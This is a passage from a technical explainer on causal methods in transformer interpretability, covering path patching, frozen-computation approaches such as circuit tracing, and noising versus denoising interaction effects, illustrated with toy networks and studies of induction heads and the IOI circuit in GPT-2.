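The input appears four times, once for each route. Labelling the copies gives

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four copies equal x, G_T(x, x, x, x) = G(x), but the researcher can give some copies the clean input and others the corrupted one. Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², the clean input is 1, and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12.

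| Copies given the corrupted input | Route | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | Straight to the output | 9 + 2 + 0 = 11 | 1 |
| x₁ | Through f₀ only | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 |
| x₂ | Through f₁ only | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5 |
| x₃ | Through f₀, then f₁ | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 |
| x₁ and x₃ | Every route through f₀ | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 10 |
| All four | Every route | 0 | 12 |

The total effect of f₀ is 10, of which 2 goes directly to the output and 8 passes through f₁. Corrupting x₃ lowers the output from 12 to 4, which shows that f₁ uses f₀'s output. The output would have stayed at 12 if f₁ didn't use it, for example if f₁ were an attention layer that read only from a part of the stream that f₀ doesn't write to.

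The four single-route effects add up to 16, not 12. Corrupting the routes one after another, and leaving each one corrupted, makes the effects add up, but they then depend on the order. If x₂ goes before x₃, their effects are 5 and 4, and if x₃ goes first, they are 1 and 8. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, analyzed this problem for a cause with two mediators, one of which affects the other, which gives the same four routes. Each route has eight possible effects, depending on the state of the others, and 24 of the 4,096 ways to pick one effect per route add up to the total.

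The choice of version sometimes makes little difference. From data on 1,275 Russian men, Daniel and colleagues estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. Their estimates of the part carried only by the enzyme GGT ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg across versions.

### Testing an account of induction heads

Wang and colleagues use the copied graph to corrupt a route they suspect is important and look for a large drop. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead use it to corrupt every route that is unimportant under a hypothesis and check whether anything changes. They average the absolute change in loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) over tokens, divide it by the change that a baseline hypothesis produces, and subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained. Taking the absolute value prevents increases on some tokens from cancelling decreases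 on others. The 0.46 gap between the IOI circuit and the full model is a difference between averages, so it could hide such cancellation.

"Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" tests the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. An induction head continues repeated text, for example by predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". On the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token before it. The key at "athan" therefore encodes that the previous token was "N". At the second "N", the induction head's query matches this key, and the head copies "athan".

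This account implies that each input to the induction heads depends on very few routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the inputs separately and then together on 100,000 text excerpts. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it gives the same loss as the model on every token.

| Input to the induction heads | Routes in the standard account | Proportion explained | Routes added | Proportion explained after the addition |
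|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The token being copied, read directly | 64.1% | The same token, through first-layer heads | 86.2% |
| Query | The current token, read directly | 48.7% | The same token, through first-layer heads | 72.6% |
| Key | Earlier tokens, through the previous-token head | 53.3% | Only the preceding token, but through any first-layer head | 55.8% |
| All three together | | 28.2% | | 48.6% |

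The joint result is the lowest because each separate test corrupts only one of the three inputs. The explanation seems half right when each part is tested separately, but in the joint test it explains little more than a quarter of what the heads do.

The added routes in the table account for several first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the current token. The key improved very little, which suggested that tokens further back matter too. Extending the window to three tokens raised the joint figure to 55.2%.

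To find what was missing, they looked for tokens on which the corrupted model did worse, and found that it often did worse on names that had appeared earlier in the text. They proposed that one induction head, 1.5, also "parrots", meaning that it raises the probability of certain earlier tokens whether or not the preceding tokens match. Adding the routes needed for parroting brought the figure to 73.5%, so about a quarter of the heads' effect remained unexplained even in a small model without MLPs.

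A high score does not guarantee a complete account, as with the IOI circuit that left out the backups, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the backup network, if only the route from u through A to the output stays clean, the output is 2 + 0.7 × max(0, 0 − 0) = 2, which matches the full network exactly. The hypothesis therefore scores 100% even though it leaves out B.

### The recanting witness

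Suppose the input u is the cause and we want its effect along the route u → A → output. The output has to receive A's corrupted value, 0, while B still receives A's clean value, 2. Because A lies on both the chosen route and a bypass, u → A → B → output, the calculation requires it to have two values at once. A variable in this position is called a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their testimony.

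In a population, a recanting witness prevents us from estimating the effect along some routes. In the blood pressure study, drinking can affect body mass index (BMI), and BMI affects both blood pressure and GGT. To measure the route through BMI alone, we would need to know a man's blood pressure if his BMI were what drinking would make it, but his GGT were what it would be at the BMI he would have without drinking. According to Daniel and colleagues, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed that we can identify the direct route and the route through GGT alone from data, but neither route through BMI, even with strong assumptions about confounding. Identifying those two routes requires knowing how a man's BMI with heavy drinking relates to his BMI without it, and no one observes both. Daniel and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for every possible strength of that relation.

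As with natural effects, a network poses no such difficulty, because a researcher can record A under both inputs and send each value where it is needed. Wang and colleagues' algorithm routinely does this for MLPs between the sender and the receiver, passing their altered outputs to the receiver and their clean outputs to other heads. In the joint test of the induction account, the induction heads' keys use the previous-token head's clean output, while their queries and values use its corrupted output.

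But no prompt makes the network run this way. The copied graph matches the network only when all the copies get the same input, so one could object that a path-specific effect describes a different function. The same objection applies to almost any ablation. Setting A to 0 while u stays at 1, for instance, also creates a state that no input produces. The copied graph uses the network's weights and equations, so it is a fair test of a claim about what a component's equation depends on. For example, the name movers' queries depend on the S-inhibition heads, and corrupting that dependence alone lowers the logit difference.

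The objection does apply to claims about what a route does in ordinary use. In the backup network, the route from A through B has an effect of −1.4, but B is 0 on every ordinary input, so the effect matters only if something damages A. Claims about normal operation therefore also need evidence from unmodified runs. Wang and colleagues have some such evidence for the S-inhibition heads, because the name movers favour "Mary" in ordinary runs and the intact model does worse on prompts that repeat both names.

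A receiver may also respond strangely to a stream that is part clean and part corrupted. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce this risk by using the same corrupted prompt for all the routes they call unimportant. For example, if three layers compute the same function and a later layer averages their outputs, a single corrupted prompt gives an average that the network could produce in a normal run, but three different prompts may give one that it could not. Clean and corrupted routes are still mixed, so a large effect is weaker evidence when the clean and corrupted prompts differ in many ways.

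### Cost and automation

Path patching requires many model runs. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers takes a clean run, a corrupted run, and a frozen and a final run for each head, or 290 runs per pair of prompts. That is about twice as many as for total effects, and the process must be repeated for each new set of receivers. Testing every complete route is impractical. If a route can pass through or skip each of the model's 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, there are 2²⁴ routes, or about 16.8 million, even without separating heads or positions.

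Automated methods therefore test edges, which are single connections between two components. Barez and colleagues describe two main approaches. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) starts at the output and works backwards, path-patching one edge at a time. It deletes an edge if the effect is below a threshold and otherwise goes on to the edges that feed into it. This still requires a run for every edge, and the result depends on the threshold and the order of the tests.

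Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the runs with an estimate:

effect of an edge ≈ (slope of the output with respect to the edge's value) × (clean value − corrupted value)

EAP takes the values from two forward runs and the slopes for every edge from one backward pass. The estimate is accurate when the output changes linearly between the two values. In the backup network, it gives 1 × (2 − 0) = 2 for the edge from A to the output, which is exact. For the edge from A to B, the clean input is at the kink of the max function, where software usually takes the slope to be 0, so EAP gives 0, while path patching gives −1.4. Later variants improve the slope estimates or separate the token positions.

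Neither method would find B, because B is 0 on both inputs. ACDC would delete the edge from B to the output and never test the edge from A to B.

Another way to save computation is to discard most heads before path patching. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) does this with two pruning scores. One combines the size of a head's weights with its activations, and the other uses the difference between its activations on clean and corrupted prompts. Path patching then runs only on heads that at least one score selects. Across two GPT-2 models, two Qwen models and five tasks, pruning removed 56% of the heads on average. Including the pruning step, the method needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model.

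The faster search finds somewhat different circuits. Andersen and colleagues measured how much of the model's logit difference remains when every head outside a circuit is set to its corrupted value. Their circuits kept 70% on average, compared with 76% for those from full path patching. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the faster search recovered 18 of the 21 heads that automated path patching had found. In GPT-2 large, it recovered 92 of 193, and its circuit kept 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the path patching circuit. The method also leaves out MLPs, which some tasks, such as recalling facts, depend on heavily.

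The path-patching circuits are also an imperfect reference. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes the documentation of a Python function, a circuit chosen by pruning alone lacked 28% of the heads that path patching found, yet it kept 69% of the logit difference, compared with 65% for the path-patching circuit. The pruned circuit was slightly larger, with 52 heads instead of 46.

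## Freezing later computation

When Wang and colleagues patched a path, they held the attention heads at their clean outputs and let the MLPs respond. If they had frozen the MLPs too, they would have measured a different effect for some heads. A researcher therefore has to choose which later variables to freeze, and if n variables come after the component, there are 2ⁿ possible choices. She also has to choose what values to hold them at, usually their values in the run before the replacement.

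### What each choice lets through

Most experiments use a setting close to one of the five below. Each row also freezes everything in the rows above it. An attention pattern is the weights that a head assigns to the positions it reads from.

| Frozen | What can still respond | What the measured effect leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every later component | Nothing, so this is the total effect |
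| Normalization scales | All later heads and MLPs | Repair or damage from rescaling |
| Attention patterns | What the heads copy, and the MLPs | Changes in where later heads attend |
| Attention outputs | The MLPs | Any change that has to move between positions |
| MLP outputs | Nothing | Every response, so this is the direct effect |

The measured effect of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit depends greatly on what is frozen. Their signal starts at the second "John" and affects where the name movers attend through the S-inhibition heads. If a researcher replaces the duplicate-token heads' output and freezes only the scales, the whole chain responds. If the attention patterns are also frozen, the altered signal still reaches the end of the sentence, but the name movers attend to "Mary" as before. If the attention outputs are frozen, the altered signal stays at the second "John".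 An experiment with frozen patterns would therefore make the duplicate-token heads look unimportant, although the circuit depends heavily on them.

A researcher can also depart from this order, for example by freezing the MLPs while attention recomputes.

### Severing the MLPs

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of that kind, meant to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For example, the model should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Over 1,000 such prompts, it gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, here "The Space Needle", reduced this to 8.47%.

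"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored one hidden state in the noisy run to its clean value and let the rest of the model recompute. A hidden state here is the whole residual stream at one position after one layer. The effect is the resulting increase in the correct answer's probability over the noisy run. At the last token of the subject's name, it peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, out of the 18.6 points that the noise had removed. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, but restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers together recovered up to 6.6 points at that position, compared with only 1.6 for ten attention layers.

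To test whether the hidden states depended on the MLPs for their effect, they severed the MLPs:

1. Run the noisy prompt and save the output of every MLP layer at the chosen position.
2. Run it again with the clean hidden state restored after one layer, and let everything later respond.
3. Repeat step 2, but overwrite the later MLP outputs at that position with the saved ones.

The drop in the effect between steps 2 and 3 is the part that depends on those MLPs' outputs changing. For states in the lowest layers, this was the whole effect, since restoring them no longer helped once the MLPs were frozen. For states in higher layers, freezing the MLPs made little difference. Freezing the attention layers instead produced no such transition between lower and higher layers.

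Meng and colleagues describe the severed run as measuring path-specific effects, here along the paths that avoid the MLPs at that position. Attention heads and the MLPs at other positions still recompute. The result supports their claim that a clean subject name affects the answer mainly after the middle MLP layers have processed it. It is weaker evidence that those layers store the fact, because freezing an MLP that only rewrote the name into a form later heads could read would cause the same drop. The frozen MLPs also kept adding outputs computed from a noisy name, which may have interfered with the restored state.

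Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found the same pattern in GPT-J, with a large gap between the intact and severed runs that shrank after layer 8. They used this result to choose layers 3 to 8 for editing facts. The results differ for other kinds of information. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) applied the test to relations, the links between subjects and their answers, and found that severing attention layers 10 to 20 also mattered. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reproduced the separation between MLPs and attention for facts, but not for agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this book" and "these books". For agreement, the MLPs had their strongest effects in layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked near layer 25.

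### Making the effects linear

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) froze attention patterns and normalization for a different purpose. They wanted to graph the steps by which a model reaches an answer on one prompt, with a number on each arrow for the strength of the effect. They studied a small 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Their nodes are features instead of heads or neurons. A feature is a unit in a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that they train to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with only a few units active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to predict a particular next word.

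Two nonlinearities remain between one feature and the next once transcoders have taken the place of the MLPs. A head's output at position t is

output at t = sum over earlier positions i of (attention weight from t to i) × V × (stream at i) / s

where V is a matrix fixed by the model's weights and s is the normalization scale. In an ordinary run, the attention weights and s both depend on the stream, so doubling the stream's content need not double the output. If the weights and s keep the values they had on this prompt, the formula is a sum with constant coefficients. The input to a later feature is then

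input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes of (activation of the node) × (weight from the node to t)

Suppose that two earlier features have activations 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25. They contribute 1.5 and −0.5, so the later feature receives 1.0. Each contribution is the same whether or not the other feature is present, so the order in which they are removed doesn't matter. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that the sum must pass for the later feature to become active. Ameisen and colleagues also add a correction for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the frozen model's activations and output match the original model's exactly on the prompt. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for other models that have trained transcoders.

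These effects are direct only relative to the chosen features. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. In two graphs of a single prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the researchers saw in the longer one.

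### What frozen attention hides

With the patterns frozen, the graph shows what each head copied but not why it attended there. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the right first letters. "National" has almost no influence on the answer in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which their method does not explain.

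The gate network has the same problem if we treat G as an attention weight. G is 1 on the clean input, so freezing it turns output = A × (1 + G) into output = 2A, which is 4u. The graph of the frozen network has one path, from u through A to the output, with an effect of 4. It has no arrow from u to G, although giving G its corrupted value and leaving A unchanged would cut the output to 2.

| Input u | Output with G frozen at 1 | Output with G recomputed |
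|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 |

The two versions agree on the clean and corrupted inputs, so a test using only those two would not reveal the error. They differ in between, and the difference becomes large when the input goes beyond the normal range. For A alone, the frozen version is exact, because G doesn't depend on A.

Freezing the attention patterns splits the explanation of a transformer into two parts, what the heads do given where they attend and why they attend there. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the second part can be studied separately, through the queries and keys that produce the patterns. For tasks like IOI, where the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, most of the interesting computation would be in the second part.

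### Testing the graph on the real model

A graph computed from a frozen model is a hypothesis about the unfrozen model. Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs by changing features in the original model. In their method, constrained patching, they change a feature's activation and add the changed output over a chosen range of layers. The MLPs within that range do not recompute, so their outputs differ only by the change the researchers made. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs respond as usual.

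Moving the end of the range to a later layer freezes more of the model. In the "DAG" example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layers 13 and above that promote the letters of the acronym. If the graph is right, suppressing "Analytics" should have about the same effect on the answer wherever the range ends before layer 13, because the later features can still respond. The effect should shrink as the range extends over those layers. Comparing these effects tests a claim about an intermediate step, which a single total effect cannot do.

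Other tests reversed the sign of a group of features and recorded the effect on later groups. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, which has the same rough size but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The interventions generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

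Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Agreement was weaker for the frozen model as a whole. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the frozen and original models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The errors grew over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect the frozen normalization is responsible, because its scale can't adjust when the stream grows or shrinks.

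The tests on individual prompts are easier to pass for two reasons. First, the researchers also kept the attention patterns fixed there, at their values from the undisturbed run. The tests can therefore reveal errors in the graph's account of how features affect one another through copying and MLPs, but not an effect on attention that the graph has missed. Second, for each group of features in the acronym study, they chose the endpoint of the patching range that suppressed the answer most. This is reasonable for testing whether a path can affect the answer, but it probably overstates how much the path matters when all later layers are free to respond.

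### From a frozen contribution to a modular role

Freezing appears to solve the problem that components have no fixed contribution. One could argue that a component's role is the contribution it makes regardless of what other components do. On this view, ablation fails to measure the role because other components respond. Freezing stops them from responding, so the contribution measured in a frozen network is the component's role.

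The argument confuses a contribution that stays the same because the other components are frozen with one that stays the same when they change. A role is modular only in the second case, and a frozen run provides no evidence of that. In the gate network, every measurement of A's direct effect is perfectly repeatable, but the value at which the experimenter holds G determines the result.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's effect does not depend on the values in the rest of the network if everything after the component is affine, meaning linear apart from an added constant. Freezing the attention patterns, the scales and the MLP outputs makes the later computation affine, which is why frozen measurements look so well behaved. But the frozen values become the coefficients, so the effect still depends on context through them.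 In the gate network, for example, the coefficient on A is 1 + G.

In the backup network, A passes the test that it failed in the gate network, since its direct effect is 2 at every value of B. B fails, even though only the sum comes after it, because its contribution on the clean input grows as A falls. Freezing later variables cannot prevent this, because A comes before B. Likewise, in a transformer, the contribution of every head and MLP that reads the residual stream can depend on the components before it.

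A defender of freezing can reply that a component's role doesn't have to be the same in every context. On the clean input, with G at 1, each unit of A adds two units to the output. This is true and explains why the output is 4. It becomes misleading only when someone leaves out these conditions. On this view, a frozen effect describes a role in a stated context, which includes the prompt, the variables held fixed and their values.

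This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the argument's intended conclusion. A role defined relative to one run describes that run. Researchers can test whether it extends to other runs by repeating the measurement on other prompts and with other components ablated. If G were 1 on every input of interest, A's coefficient would be 2 on all of them. On the corrupted input the coefficient is 1, so the claim does not hold there.

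Ameisen and colleagues looked for effects that hold in every context. One feature can influence another without an attention head in between, by writing to the residual stream that the other reads. The strength of this link is the first feature's activation times a "virtual weight", which depends only on the features' weights and so is the same on every prompt. But for a feature that promotes names of games, many of the strongest virtual weights were to features with no clear relation to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects the model's behaviour.

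To filter out such links, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together on real text. Many more of the top links then made sense. The correction makes the result depend on context again, through the text used to measure the activations. A drawback is that some very small virtual weights ended up among the strong links because their features are so often active together.

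### States that no input produces

Even a component's role relative to a context is in doubt if the frozen run puts the network in a state it never enters by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows with simple geometry how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first neuron's value from the natural point (1, 0) with the second's from the natural point (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper proves that mixing values in this way eventually leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes. Freezing also mixes values, since it combines a replaced component with later outputs from a different run.

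Leaving the natural region is harmless if the next layer's weights send the difference to zero, because that layer's output is then unchanged. The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are units that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but become active after an intervention. One example in the paper is a circuit whose three hidden units' outputs are added to give a score, where a positive score means class A. On natural inputs from class A, the third unit is always 0. The researchers then add the average difference between the two classes to inputs from class B, expecting the circuit to switch to class A. It does, but on one of the two inputs the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit. Someone who looked only at the output would think this confirmed a mechanism that class A inputs never use.

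Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the same patched state gives class A when a value from the surrounding context is below 0.75, and class C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the patch, the output would not be class C until that value reached 1. An intervention can therefore look safe on the prompts a researcher tests but change the model's behaviour on others.

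The paper tested three other methods on real models: adding average differences between classes, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into features), and swapping parts of activations along directions learned for that purpose. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from one another. The experiments didn't include freezing, so they make the objection plausible but don't measure how serious it is for a frozen run. According to the paper, the differences do not by themselves make the methods' conclusions wrong.

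How much the objection matters depends on how much is frozen. If everything is frozen, a hidden pathway cannot open, because the only operation applied to the mixed stream is a sum. The danger is greater when some nonlinear components recompute on a mixture of the two runs. In the severed test, attention heads read a stream that contains a clean hidden state and MLP outputs from a noisy run. The noise is also a problem in itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested which GPT-2 heads use a number in the prompt. Corrupting the input with noise implicated heads 5.6 and 6.1, because the model became less likely to continue with any number. Swapping in a different number had no such effect through those heads. In circuit tracing, reversing a feature's sign gives it a negative activation, which it can never have in an ordinary run.

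Whether the unnatural mixed state is a problem depends on the claim as well as the method. A researcher who says that a head's output adds 0.5 to the logit difference on a prompt is describing a sum, and the mixed state does not make that sum wrong. But if she says that later heads use this output in ordinary text, a response that appears only in the mixed state could mislead her.

The paper on divergent representations recommends reporting how far altered activations are from natural ones and repeating interventions in several contexts. For learned interventions, it also tests an extra training term that pulls altered activations towards natural ones with the same meaning. On a synthetic task, the term reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. Across the paper's synthetic transfer tests, greater distance during training was associated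 with lower accuracy on a new set of classes and accounted for 73% of the variance. Freezing involves no training, so a researcher can't add such a term, but she can still measure the distance and compare the frozen result on prompts where the mixture is closer to a natural state.

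## Interaction: effects that arise only jointly

A frozen run measures a component's effect in one setting. To find out how much that effect depends on the rest of the network, a researcher has to compare it with the effect in a second setting. Noising and denoising provide these two settings, because the rest of the network processes the clean input in noising and the corrupted input in denoising.

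In the backup network, A's noising effect is 0.6 and its denoising effect is 2. In the gate network, they are 4 and 2. A's interaction with the rest of the network is its noising effect minus its denoising effect. This is −1.4 in the backup network, where A matters less when everything else is clean, and +2 in the gate network, where A matters more when everything else is clean.

### Four runs and three effects

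The calculation needs four runs of the model. The cause here is the input, and A is the mediator.

| Run | Input | Value of A | Output, backup network | Output, gate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 2 | 4 |
| Noised | clean | corrupted | 1.4 | 0 |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |

interaction = (clean − noised) − (denoised − corrupted)

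The same four runs split the input's total effect into three parts. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this decomposition in 2013, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply it to activation patching:

pure indirect effect = denoised − corrupted

pure direct effect = noised − corrupted

total effect of the input = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

The pure indirect effect is the effect of A's clean value alone, and the pure direct effect is the effect of the clean input while A keeps its corrupted value. In the backup network, these two effects and the interaction add up to 2 + 1.4 − 1.4 = 2. A alone would supply 2 and B alone 1.4, but B stops when A is present, so the interaction subtracts B's 1.4. In the gate network, the sum is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and half of the output exists only when A and G both have their clean values. In Pearl's example of a patient who recovers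 only with both the drug and aspirin, both pure effects are 0 and the interaction is the whole recovery.

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. If the corrupted input counts as the untreated state, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising effect, which VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the term for the noising effect, which equals the total effect minus Pearl's natural direct effect. The natural indirect effect of A in the backup network is therefore 2 in Pearl's usage and 0.6 in theirs. The terms "noising effect" and "denoising effect" avoid the ambiguity.

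### Why direct and indirect effects do not add up

Interaction is the difference between the total effect and the sum of the direct and indirect effects when those two are measured from the same starting point.

| Starting point | Backup: direct + indirect | Gate: direct + indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 1.4 + 2 = 3.4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Clean run | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Total effect of the input | 2 | 4 |

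The sum of the direct and indirect effects leaves out the interaction when both are measured from the corrupted run, and counts it twice when both are measured from the clean run. If one effect is measured from each run, the sum equals the total effect. In the backup network, the direct effect from the corrupted run is 1.4 and the indirect effect from the clean run is 0.6, which add up to the total effect of 2.

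Vig and colleagues took their sums from one starting point, and these came close to the total because the attention heads' interactions were small on average. They stated and checked this condition.

*CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that a token's total effect is the sum of its direct and indirect effects, but does not mention that this holds only without interaction. The method discards the visual tokens that matter least to the answer, in order to speed up models that answer questions about images. The paper defines a token's direct effect as the effect of adding the token while the other tokens' hidden states stay as they would be without it. The indirect effect is the effect of changing those hidden states to what they would be with the token, while the token itself stays absent. Both are measured from the run without the token, so their sum leaves out any interaction.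 The paper's three formal assumptions concern smoothness, the match between statistical independence and the causal graph, and confounding, and none of them rules out interaction. For a token that behaves like the input of the gate network, the sum would be 2 and the total 4.

The mistake weakens the justification for the pruning more than the pruning itself, because the algorithm ranks tokens by scores computed from gradients, not by the two effects. Dropping the mediation step lowered the average benchmark score of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, only from 63.2 to 63.0.

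### Why a transformer always has a bypass

If the input affected the output only through a single component, that component's interaction effect would be zero. Restoring its clean value in the corrupted run would reproduce the clean output, and inserting its corrupted value in the clean run would reproduce the corrupted output, so the noising and denoising effects would be equal.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream prevents this. Each component only adds to the stream, so whatever component a researcher picks, the input also reaches the later layers around it. Call the component's output h on the clean input and h′ on the corrupted one, and call the rest of the stream, the bypass, r and r′. If Ψ is the function that the later layers compute from the stream, then

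interaction = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′) − Ψ(r′ + h) + Ψ(r′ + h′)

The four arguments are the corners of a parallelogram, with one side for the change in the component and another for the change in the bypass. When Ψ is smooth, the interaction equals the change in the component times the change in the bypass times the average curvature of Ψ between them. Curvature here means how much the effect of moving the stream in one direction changes as the stream moves in another. This gives an upper bound:

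size of interaction ≤ (length of h − h′) × (length of r − r′) × (largest curvature in the parallelogram)

In the gate network, each unit of A adds 1 + G to the output, so raising G by 1 raises the effect of each unit of A by 1. The curvature is therefore 1 everywhere. A changes by 2 and G by 1, so the interaction is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The bound does not apply to the backup network, which isn't smooth because it consists of flat pieces that meet at the kink of the max function, but the four-run formula still gives −1.4. Softmax, layer normalization and the usual smooth activation functions of language models meet the smoothness condition, but kinked activations such as ReLU do not.

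The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass does not change between the two inputs, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively. Additivity is a weaker condition than linearity, so the response can be nonlinear and the interaction still zero. If the output were A² + G, the four runs of the gate network would give 5 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 0.

The bound explains why the choice of corrupted prompt matters so much. A corrupted prompt that is close to the original changes the activations less, which limits the interaction more tightly. In the cases Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, the agreement between ranking components by noising and by denoising ranged from 0.10 to 0.996, where 1 means the same order. The lowest value came from GPT-2 XL on the "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later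 year.

### Interaction in the IOI heads

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small is a good place to test whether interactions are meaningful, because Wang and colleagues had already sorted its heads into groups and removed whole groups at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of an IOI sentence and a version of it with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues could not, because no input produces the average activation and so there is no corrupted run in which to restore the clean value.

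| Head | Group | Noising effect (rank of 144) | Denoising effect (rank of 144) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 (20) | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 |
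| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 (7) | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 |

The name movers have negative interactions. The clean output of head 9.9 adds 2.575 to the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on a prompt with unrelated names, but removing it from a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because other components compensate for most of the loss. Removing head 9.6 slightly improves the answer.

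The S-inhibition, duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. Removing them does serious damage, but restoring any one of them in the corrupted run does almost nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted prompt, which has no repeated name for these heads to work on. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers have nothing useful to copy even when the signal about which name to avoid is restored.

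The two rankings therefore miss different heads. With a cutoff of 26 heads, the size of the circuit, ranking by noising keeps all nine heads that detect the repetition (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads), while ranking by denoising loses eight of them. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising, so denoising keeps all four and noising loses at least one. A researcher who used only one ranking would get a plausible but incomplete list.

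The two rankings can also agree and still miss heads that matter. When the corrupted prompt came from symmetric token replacement, which swaps a token for a similar one, the interactions shrank sharply and the two rankings nearly matched. Zhang and Nanda's swap of the second "John" for "Mary" is an example, and it leaves a repeated name in the prompt. With this swap, noising would put all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated.

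The averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but they describe individual prompts poorly. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the magnitude of its mean.

### AND, OR and where the analogy fails

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates, and the sign of the interaction matches their gates neatly. Let the output be 1 when the gate is satisfied and 0 otherwise:

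| Output | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

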